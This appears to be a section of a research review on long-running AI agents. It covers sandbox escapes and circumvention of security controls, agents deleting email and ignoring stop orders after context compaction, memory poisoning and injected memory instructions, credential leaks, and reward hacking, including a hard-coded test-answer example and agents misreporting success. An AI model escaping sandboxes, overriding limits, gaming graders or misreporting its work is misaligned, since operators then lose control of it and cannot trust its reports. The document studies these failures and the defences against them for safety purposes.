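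One case came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions call for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the agent found a weakness in it and posted the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

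The disclosure did little harm, and it fits Bouke's model well. The sandbox presumably had the same weakness when earlier models ran in it, but it hadn't mattered because they gave up readily. In the model's terms, b was never zero, and OpenAI found this out when g fell. The hour of searching also gives reason to doubt that the hazards are constant, since an agent can learn something about the barrier from each failure.

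It is less clear whether the agent knowingly overstepped. It had two conflicting instructions and may have prioritized the wrong one, although a sandbox that blocks outside access strongly suggests which one the operator meant. There is less doubt about the model that worked around a security control, because it openly said it was doing so. A system that approves actions one at a time could have accepted each step of that workaround.

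OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the failures into new evaluations and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, which corresponds to raising d. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of those, the model responded to a missing resource by exploring other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

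The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but doubted that forgetting was the real problem. In his view, the model's goals were overriding its instructions, and the new safeguards mostly catch bad attempts without removing the motivation to make them. The security control case supports the first point, since a model that explains how it is getting round a control has not forgotten that the control exists. On the second point, OpenAI says that training improved the model's behaviour on long runs. But the only test it describes in any detail, the replay, concerned what the safeguards caught. A lower rate of attempts would be better evidence that the model itself had changed.

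### More reasoning without more violations

A model can also put more work into a task by reasoning for longer before each action. Developers control this with a setting called reasoning effort. *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether the setting affects how often agents break rules. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol at low and maximum effort through 14 simulated office jobs, such as coding invoices and sorting bug reports.

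The goal of each job was a score of 100%, but one or two items could not be completed legitimately, so an honest agent could reach only 80% to 90%. The agent also had a tool that it might be tempted to use, though company policy reserved it for someone else. In one version of each job, the environment included a statement that the tool would raise the score. In another, the tool did raise the score, but the agent could discover this only by querying the scoring rules. In a third, the tool had no effect on the score.

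Neither model called the prohibited tool in any of the 840 runs. Higher effort changed how often the agents looked up the rules. The share of runs in which Terra queried the rules rose from 47.6% to 72.6% where the tool secretly worked, and from 39.3% to 78.6% where it did nothing. Because the rise was larger where the tool did nothing, Terra doesn't seem to have been looking for a loophole.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experience. It also contrasts with a chart in OpenAI's report on its separate Hugging Face incident, in which some tasks were impossible. As Bouke reads the chart, the agents' use of an unauthorised message board rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke's explanation is that Xu and Wu gave their agents feasible tasks and that the scaffold blocked the prohibited tools. With b equal to zero, the agents could not have committed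 a violation, however often they tried.

The warning is fair for any evaluation that counts only successful violations, but the part about blocked tools doesn't match what Xu and Wu did. Their prohibited tool worked in two of the three versions. They also found no rejected calls to it in their logs, so the agents were not trying and failing. The agents' disposition to attempt a violation, a, came out as zero.

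A better explanation is that the tasks were feasible. Agents could not reach the 100% target, but the policy gave them an approved way to set aside items they could not complete, and an agent that used it had done the whole job correctly. An agent with an impossible task and no such option can only keep trying, stop or overstep. The prohibition was also explicit and stayed in the agents' standing instructions throughout, so the experiment did not test vague rules or rules that had dropped out of the context.

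The runs were also short, with at most 20 turns in most jobs and 32 in the rest. Across all 840 runs, zero violations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.36% per run. Assuming 20 turns per run and a constant risk, that upper limit is about 0.018% per turn, or 16% over 1,000 turns. The actual risk could be far lower, but runs this short can't establish that. The result is reassuring about whether the effort setting makes these models less safe in brief office tasks with clear rules, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that works for three days.

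### When limits drop out of the context

The second mechanism is that an agent can lose an instruction during a long task, so it may overstep even if it isn't unusually persistent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to her email (account reproduced in Willison, 2026). She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses earlier context to make room for more, and she says the agent lost her instruction when this happened. It began deleting emails in bulk. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times within three minutes while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

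The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue herself. It is plausible, but it doesn't account for the failure of her orders to stop. She gave them after the compaction, so the summary could not have dropped them. Either the agent ignored them or the scaffold didn't pass them on in time.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment with almost the same instruction. An agent running the model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and had to wait for permission before acting. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

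*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) tested how much of this kind of failure comes from the missing limits themselves. The study varied three factors independently: pressure to finish, such as an approaching deadline; whether the agent's limits were still in its context; and whether it had access to a tool that would cross those limits. Five models carried out simulated tasks in 16 domains, including email, procurement and cloud systems, in a total of 1,800 runs. Every task had a safe way to proceed. The researchers counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed the simulated system, so what they call loss of control is a scope escape.

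The first 1,200 runs covered every combination of the factors in six domains. Each figure below comes from 300 runs, half of them under high pressure.

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits degraded | 0% | 55% |

The formula e = a × b predicts this pattern. If the agent has no means of crossing a limit, b is zero and its disposition makes no difference. When the tool is available and nothing blocks it, b is one, and the gap between 9.33% and 55% reflects how much more often the agents chose to use it. Pressure mattered less. With the limits degraded and the tool available, high pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models. Even with their instructions fully visible, the agents overstepped in 28 runs (9.33%).

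Ying and colleagues then tested agents in ten new domains, with high pressure and an unsafe tool in every run. With degraded limits, the agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the same tasks with the original limits in the context throughout, the rate fell to 0%, even though the agents still had the tool and faced the same deadline.

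A further test in four of those domains separated the effect of compaction from the effect of losing the limits. Agents committed no violations when the summary they received included the limits, the same result as with the full context, but committed violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them.

In one of the tasks, the operator asks the agent to plan how to undo a failed software update but forbids it to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check fails, the agent must report the problem and wait for the person in charge of the release. The check fails, and a tool that can undo the update on the live system then becomes available. An agent given a summary containing the objective, the failed check and the availability of a direct route changed the live system. The same model asked for permission when the summary also included the prohibition.

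This is closer to an honest mistake than to knowing overreach, because anyone who had read only the first summary might have done the same. But an agent doesn't have to act just because limits are missing from a summary. In a task about abusive accounts, two models received the same degraded summary, and one suspended five accounts while the other asked first.

The simulation can't show how often limits disappear in practice, because the researchers deliberately left them out of the degraded summaries. It also made overstepping easy by presenting the forbidden tool when it would be useful and doing nothing to block it. A real system might have refused the command, or an agent might never have found the tool. The 87% comes from the four domains with the highest violation rates in the previous test, so it is not an average over ordinary work. No real customer or database was at stake, and the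 models may have recognised the simulation.

### How often summaries lose the limits

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had models write the summaries themselves. Chen gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of routine work, and finally a request that would break a rule. With the full context, no model broke the rules. After one compaction, the models broke them in 30% of runs. They did so in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it had kept the rule.

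Violation rates ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to zero for GLM-5.1. GLM's result depended on how well it summarised. On rules specific to an organisation, it committed violations in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction had much less effect on general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data, because models tend to follow them even when nobody states them. It raised violations by 6 percentage points for these norms and by 50 for the organisation's own rules. A test that checks only whether an agent still refuses obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

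Chen forced the models to write very short summaries, which raises the rates. When Chen varied the length, the rule remained in 88% of summaries limited to 300 words and 23% of those limited to 15. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic conditions, using 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The researchers identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary contained them.

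The summaries kept 81% of the instructions, far more than the roughly 17% that Salle and colleagues cite from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which mostly used open-weight models with smaller contexts. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build by rereading the files it has written, but an instruction to leave the billing code alone may exist only in the conversation.

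The losses also accumulate. Salle and colleagues gave agents a benchmark task of rebuilding a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth about 1.9. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that disappears once rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though the prompt asked them to preserve constraints. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks however early the scaffold compacted their contexts, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice that rules were missing.

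A longer task involves more attempts and more compactions, and each compaction can make the next attempt riskier. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. If real tasks behave even roughly like this, e rises during the run, and an estimate that assumes the hazard stays at its early level will be too low for the rest of the run.

Lost rules only partly explain what agents do on long tasks. In the program-rebuilding runs, Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Cheating may even cause rules to be lost, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in its summary.

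Still, scaffolds can partly fix the compaction problem by protecting rules from compaction or restoring them afterward. Some never compact the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the user had given the same rule in conversation, and by 45 points when the rule came from the agent's memory. Chen also tested a scaffold that copies the rules back into the context word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models under ordinary compaction and added about 47 tokens (fragments of words) each time. In a separate test with three models, agents using this scaffold completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed.

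The remedy works only if someone has written down the relevant rule. The PocketOS agent's rule was about git commands, so copying it back would not have protected the cloud volume.

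## What persistent memory adds to the risk

Compaction can make an agent lose a rule partway through a task. Persistent memory can carry an error into later tasks, including unrelated ones. Even accurate memories can cause harm if the agent uses them where they don't belong.

Suppose an office agent reads an email giving a supplier's new bank account number and saves the number in a note. Later, the scaffold merges this note with older ones about the supplier. A month after the email, a manager asks the agent to pay an invoice. The scaffold retrieves the merged note, and the agent sends money to the account in it. If that account is wrong, the error could have come from the email, the note, the merging or the retrieval. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory into writing it, storing it, retrieving it, acting on it, sharing it, and forgetting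 it or rolling it back. The harm usually appears when the agent acts, which may be weeks after the mistake that caused it.

### What the agent writes down

An agent that learns from experience has to choose which experiences to keep, and the obvious choice is to keep what worked. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write this rule as

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ}

Here M(t) is the memory after t tasks, q is a task, s is the strategy the agent used on it, and r is its score. The agent stores the strategy if the score exceeds a threshold δ. The rule does not depend on whether the strategy was safe. If a coding agent skips a privacy check and still gets full marks, it will store that shortcut and probably use it again. Cheng and colleagues call such shortcuts toxic and suggest that, in the extreme case, they could dominate the memory.

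Their experiments found something milder. Agents worked through ordinary problems in maths, science, coding and tool use, and were told only whether each final answer was correct. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents for safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness. With a memory method called ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2's pass rate on the tool-use version of these tests fell from 75.8% to 58.1% after 500 tasks. On the coding version it barely changed, from 84.6% to 84.4%, and with another memory method the model's science score rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. Keeping only what succeeds can make an agent less trustworthy without any attacker, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of work. The pass rate also combines several properties, so a fall doesn't prove that the agent had stored dangerous shortcuts.

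The remedy that Cheng and colleagues tested attaches two things to each stored strategy: a warning about its risks and an estimate, Q, of its usefulness. After each task, a second model judges how much the strategy contributed to the result, c, and the system updates the estimate:

Q_new = Q + αc(r − Q)

In this formula, r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how quickly Q changes. With this system, GPT-5.2's tool-use pass rate fell by only 3.4 points. Adding a separate safety filter to ReasoningBank worked about as well, and the pass rate stayed at 73.5%. Q still rewards only success, so any extra caution should come from the warnings. But in the science tests where the researchers removed the warnings, the results changed by less than a point.

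An outsider can also influence what the agent writes to memory by putting false information in a document the agent will read. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as office assistants in a simulation of 60 sessions, repeated five times, with 30 false items planted in each run. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, saved all of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 53% and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6%.

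Such caution also makes models reject legitimate information. Haiku saved only three of eight genuine supplier accounts, and GPT-6 Luna saved none. Filtering out suspicious text doesn't solve the problem either, because a false fact about a supplier can look exactly like a true one. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that screened the content of new memories blocked none of 360 poisoned ones.

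### How storage changes a memory

When an agent merges its notes, it can produce a claim that nobody made. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handled two authorised emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. Its memory condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

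Summaries can also leave out who said something. If the agent's note gives only the supplier's new account number, it doesn't show that the number came from an email rather than from the manager. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) is named after this effect, which makes information from an untrusted source look like the user's own.

Other losses build up gradually. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that tests ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. The paper distinguishes four ways memory decays. The table shows some of the worst results for each.

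| Kind of decay | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting the memory drops details | A summary kept by GPT-4o-mini had lost 88% of the facts by the end |
| Interference | The fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out | Accuracy fell by 37 points in a system that searches the raw history |
| Revision | The agent uses a value that has since changed | A system called MemoryOS, with GPT-4o-mini, gave an old value for 87% of revised facts |
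| Maintenance | A routine change, such as replacing the model, removes stored facts | One system that keeps rewriting its memory lost a further 64% of its facts |

A system that stores the whole history loses nothing, but it often retrieves an old value or one that belongs to someone else. Repeatedly rewriting a short memory makes a system better at tracking the latest value, but it loses facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best on all four measures. Decay isn't inevitable, though, since Claude Haiku 5.5's losses were 4% or less on every measure when it managed its own notes.

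To repair a memory system, its developer needs to know which stage failed. Zhu and colleagues find out by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search finds the right entries in the agent's own store. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original history. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

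- writing error = A₃ − A₂
- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- error in using the information = 1 − A₃

Suppose the agent scores 60%, 85% and 95%. Retrieval accounts for 25 points of the error, writing for 10 and use for five, so the developer should improve retrieval first. A more capable model wouldn't help much, because it can't use an entry that isn't retrieved.

A user may not notice any of this. With a simple search system, GPT-4o-mini rarely answered that it didn't know a value and increasingly gave somebody else's value instead. The prompt had asked for only a value, which discouraged that answer. But accuracy fell further when the researchers asked for a task that depended on the same fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail. AgingBench measures accuracy, not harm, but an agent could confuse two clients' bank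 accounts or rely on a withdrawn permission in the same way.

### What retrieval brings back

A larger memory gives an agent more to retrieve, including more that it shouldn't use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies details from the first patient's notes into its reply. The notes were accurate, and the assistant had good reason to keep them.

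Counting violations over time doesn't show how much memory contributes to them. When the researchers ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose with or without memory because the emails themselves became more sensitive. The researchers therefore took snapshots of the memory as it grew and tested each one with the same 40 requests, which the model answered once with the memory and once without. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

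One study tested eight memory systems on Enron mailboxes and on two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. In the simulated offices, systems that search widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50% as their memories grew. A system that favours recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose. Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some systems but did not remove it, so the contents of memory seem to matter more than the order in which they arrived.

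These percentages overstate the danger in everyday use. The researchers chose their stress-test requests because at least one memory system had failed on them in a pilot. The AI judge that assessed the replies also marked too many as unsafe. When people checked 855 pairs of replies, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, though they found none that it had missed.

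Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the size of the memory and so can't explain the rise. That is plausible but not certain, because the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe replies written with memory, compared with 5% of those written without it. Having a memory therefore affected the judge's accuracy, and more retrieved material might affect it further.

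### How a note becomes an instruction

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", the stored item's right to influence a later decision. The office agent may keep the supplier's email for reference without treating it as permission to send money. But once the scaffold puts a stored note into the context, the note appears as text alongside the user's request, and the model may follow it as if the user had written it.

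Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this on agents with tools. They placed unique strings in configuration and credential files on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, so that a simple text search could detect any leak without a judge. The agents could read these files but were not supposed to reveal the credentials in a reply, a new file or a log of tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to write a health check for a service, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes credentials.

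The researchers kept the note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes about software development. In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more frequent as this material grew. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. No agent pointed out the unsafe behaviour.

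This experiment gives clearer evidence than the office study that memory can make an agent less careful even when it adds nothing dangerous. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 requests, so each one accounts for five percentage points. The cause is also unclear. Safety instructions may carry less weight in a longer context, or routine mentions of credentials may make revealing them seem normal, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

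An attacker can exploit the same weakness. According to *Zombie Agents* (2026), untrusted content that an agent stores in one session can act as an instruction in later ones.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when their memory is already contaminated. Each of its 104 memory tasks begins with a harmful memory entry and a request that looks harmless. A safe agent recognises the bad entry, refuses to act on it and completes the legitimate part of the job. The agents used working tools in sandboxes, so the researchers could check what had changed on the system as well as what the agent reported.

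| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Recognised the danger | Completed the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 51.9% | 77.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 61.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.3% | 7.7% | 43.3% |

The twelve models in the study averaged a 42% rate of unsafe outcomes, and only the top two models in the table were below 35%. GPT-5.4's rates of task completion and unsafe outcomes add up to more than 100%, so in at least 16% of the tasks it did what the user wanted and also caused an unsafe outcome, which a user who checked only the requested work would have missed.

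In the same benchmark, prompt injection through outside content led to unsafe outcomes in only 9% of cases on average. This suggests that models check their own notes less carefully than new material, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 also served as the judge, which may have favoured its own results, but that bias probably can't explain its 22-point lead over the next model.

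The AgentCanary results don't give the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. That chance is a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(acts on it, given that it is stored)

AgentCanary measures only the second factor, because its tasks begin after the contamination, while Motwani's simulation covers both. Without any defence, planted items eventually caused a wrong action in 93% of cases with Llama 4 Maverick and 2% with Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the difference came from what the models had saved to memory. If several agents share a memory, one bad entry can reach all of them, and shared notes can also become a channel between agents, as the next section describes.

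### Defences and what they cost

If summaries can hide where a memory came from, the scaffold has to record the source separately. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes limiting the actions a memory can trigger based on its source, so that later rewording can't loosen those limits. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) explains that the source is a better guide than the content because a false statement can get a high trust score just by sounding confident.

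Motwani tested two ways of using such a record. In the first, the model could see a label on each memory showing its source and whether it was trusted, but could ignore it. In the second, the scaffold enforced the labels by giving priority to the user's own statements, preventing untrusted memories from starting actions, and requiring the user to confirm any value from outside before the agent acted on it. The table shows how often planted items succeeded and, with no attacker present, how often the agent completed a request correctly without involving the user.

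| Model | Attacks succeed: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Done without asking: no defence | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

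Labels alone were nearly enough to protect four of the models. Llama mostly ignored them, and GPT-6.1 Terra acted on untrusted memories in 145 of the 214 cases where it had nothing else to use. Enforcement protected every model as long as the simulated user was careful. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half.

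With enforcement and no attacker, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user, a drop of 3 to 14 points. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the agent could treat it as the user's own statement. Unenforced labels were more disruptive for the models that followed them. That version's scaffold merged trusted and untrusted notes and gave the result the lower trust level, so agents asked again about things the user had already told them. Keeping the two kinds of note separate avoids this.

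Motwani's system also deleted untrusted memories after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do damage, but it also removes useful facts. With enforcement, between 1% and 7% of requests lacked a detail because the agent had never saved it or it had expired.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found much smaller downsides. None of the four defences it tested measurably reduced the accuracy of an agent answering questions about long conversations, and all four together increased the number of tokens by 4.5%. But the study treated everything in those conversations as coming from the user, so the check on sources had nothing to block. Motwani's agents needed some facts from outside documents. Distrusting outside information evidently harms performance more when more of the work relies on it.

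Bhowmik also tested a filter that judged each memory as the agent retrieved it. The filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions, and a blind review found only two of 50 sampled decisions justified. Lowering the rank of untrusted memories has a similar drawback. In *Utility Under Attack*, the corrected penalty was so large that an untrusted memory could never outrank a moderately similar trusted one, even if the untrusted one was true.

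A scaffold can also check for problems after retrieval and before the agent replies. The monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97% of the memory-induced violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office. Its overall scores imply that about half its alarms were false in the medical office and three in five in the registrar's office, so it would be better suited to triggering a further check than to blocking replies. In *Memory, Know Your PLACE*, Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026) combined a check before storage with another before use. The first kept stored facts more accurate, and the second stopped ineligible memories from influencing answers when the stored facts were correct. They tested only two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

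General security add-ons helped less. Li and colleagues tested three of them on five models, against memory attacks and four other kinds of attack. The better two typically raised a combined score for safety and usefulness by 2 to 8 points out of 100, but some models scored lower with an add-on than without one.

There is less evidence for reviewing an entry before it becomes a standing rule. Chen and colleagues argue that a strategy's success shows it was useful, not that it should govern later tasks. Motwani applies a similar principle to single facts by having the user confirm them, but the user was simulated. Real people may pay less attention, and Motwani cites field studies in which large shares of users clicked through security warnings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends checking stored entries against what the agent is authorised to do before the agent can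 retrieve them, and quarantining entries from untrusted sources. Human review of rules that an agent derives from its own experience is still mostly a proposal.

### Undoing a bad memory

To undo a bad memory, the operator has to find everything the agent derived from it. Deleting the supplier's email doesn't correct the merged note, and deleting the note doesn't correct a payment schedule that the agent based on it. Motwani tested a rollback that withdraws a source and removes every memory it influenced. It worked only if the agent's note-taking had preserved the record of sources. Motwani also cites MemSecBench, a benchmark in which repairs often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one.

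*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists verified rollback among the basic defences, but few researchers have shown that it works over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that research on agent memory deals with storing and retrieving information more often than with forgetting or repairing it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on removing what an agent has derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. It is harder to show that a repair works than that an attack does, because a single success is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a repair has to hold everywhere the agent might use the information again.

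An operator can restore an earlier copy of the whole memory instead of searching for derived entries, but this discards everything the agent has learned since. It can also bring back personal data that someone has asked the operator to erase.

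## How agents game the tests that grade them

An agent that stores strategies that score well will also store the ones that fooled its grader. Operators also use scores to decide which code to accept, which model to choose and which behaviour to reward in training. Reward hacking makes scores less reliable for all these purposes, especially on long and difficult tasks.

### How a score parts from the task

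A grader can't measure everything an operator wants, so it checks a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the real goal. Suppose the shop charges £3 plus 50p per kilogram for delivery, and a developer asks an agent for a function that works out the cost. The grader has three tests: parcels of 1, 4 and 10 kilograms should cost £3.50, £5 and £8. This function passes all three:

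```
def delivery_cost(kg):
    return {1: 3.50, 4: 5.00, 10: 8.00}.get(kg, 0)
```

The function looks up the weight in a list of three stored answers and returns zero for any other weight. A version that calculates the price, `return 3 + 0.5 * kg`, gets exactly the same score. But with the list, the shop would deliver a 7-kilogram parcel for free instead of charging £6.50.

A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, would reveal the difference. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests that a program passes in each set, the gap is

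Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

With hidden tests at other weights, Δ is 1 for the list of stored answers and 0 for the real calculation.

Agents have more opportunity than chatbots to game a test, because their tools can reach it. An agent may be able to open the tests, run them hundreds of times, search for a published solution or edit the file that records the result. It can game a test without planning to deceive anyone. If the scaffold keeps whichever version scores highest, a program that returns stored answers will beat one that computes its answers but fails one test.

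*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a compiler for the programming language C. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between versions kept a later one, a 2,900-line table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

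### Four routes to an unearned score

Most test-gaming takes one of four routes, and the delivery task is simple enough to show them all.

| Route | What the agent does in the delivery task |
|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | Stores the three expected answers |
| Finding existing answers | Copies the function from a finished version it was not supposed to use |
| Altering the grader or its records | Changes the tests to match a faulty function |
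| Misreporting results | Tells the developer that the tests passed without running them |

Finding an existing answer is the hardest form of gaming to judge, because programmers look things up all the time. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that a realistic setting would not provide. In one clear case, METR (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another, in which an agent that had to recreate a software package gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

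Altering the grader can do more lasting damage, since its later results may also be wrong. Misreporting matters most when a person relies on the agent's summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. It describes agents falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Self-improving agents that report on their own progress could also misreport it.

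### How much visible tests overstate the work

SpecBench measures the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the same features as a user would, without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. For every task, Zhao and colleagues wrote a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is possible.

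In about 2,000 runs, agents nearly always did well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between the two scores grew with program size, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The gap never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on some programs over 25,000 lines. However, size is only a rough guide to the gap (R² = 0.21). Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

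Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", but they found that deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece, and the pieces worked alone but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. An agent that could not write a better database would have produced the same result, and weaker models did have larger gaps.

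The researchers also showed agents some tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Missing information therefore explains some of the gap, and lack of ability probably explains more. SpecBench is good evidence that test results can greatly overstate the quality of a large program, but we can't infer much from it about how often agents cheat.

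### How often evaluators catch agents cheating

METR reviews what agents did during its tests to look for cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In the Frontier Risk Report, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* both include this finding. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knows of no agent that took extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

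Cheating on this scale can make a capability test useless. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
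| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating runs as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be false. Leaving those runs out removes most of the information about the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

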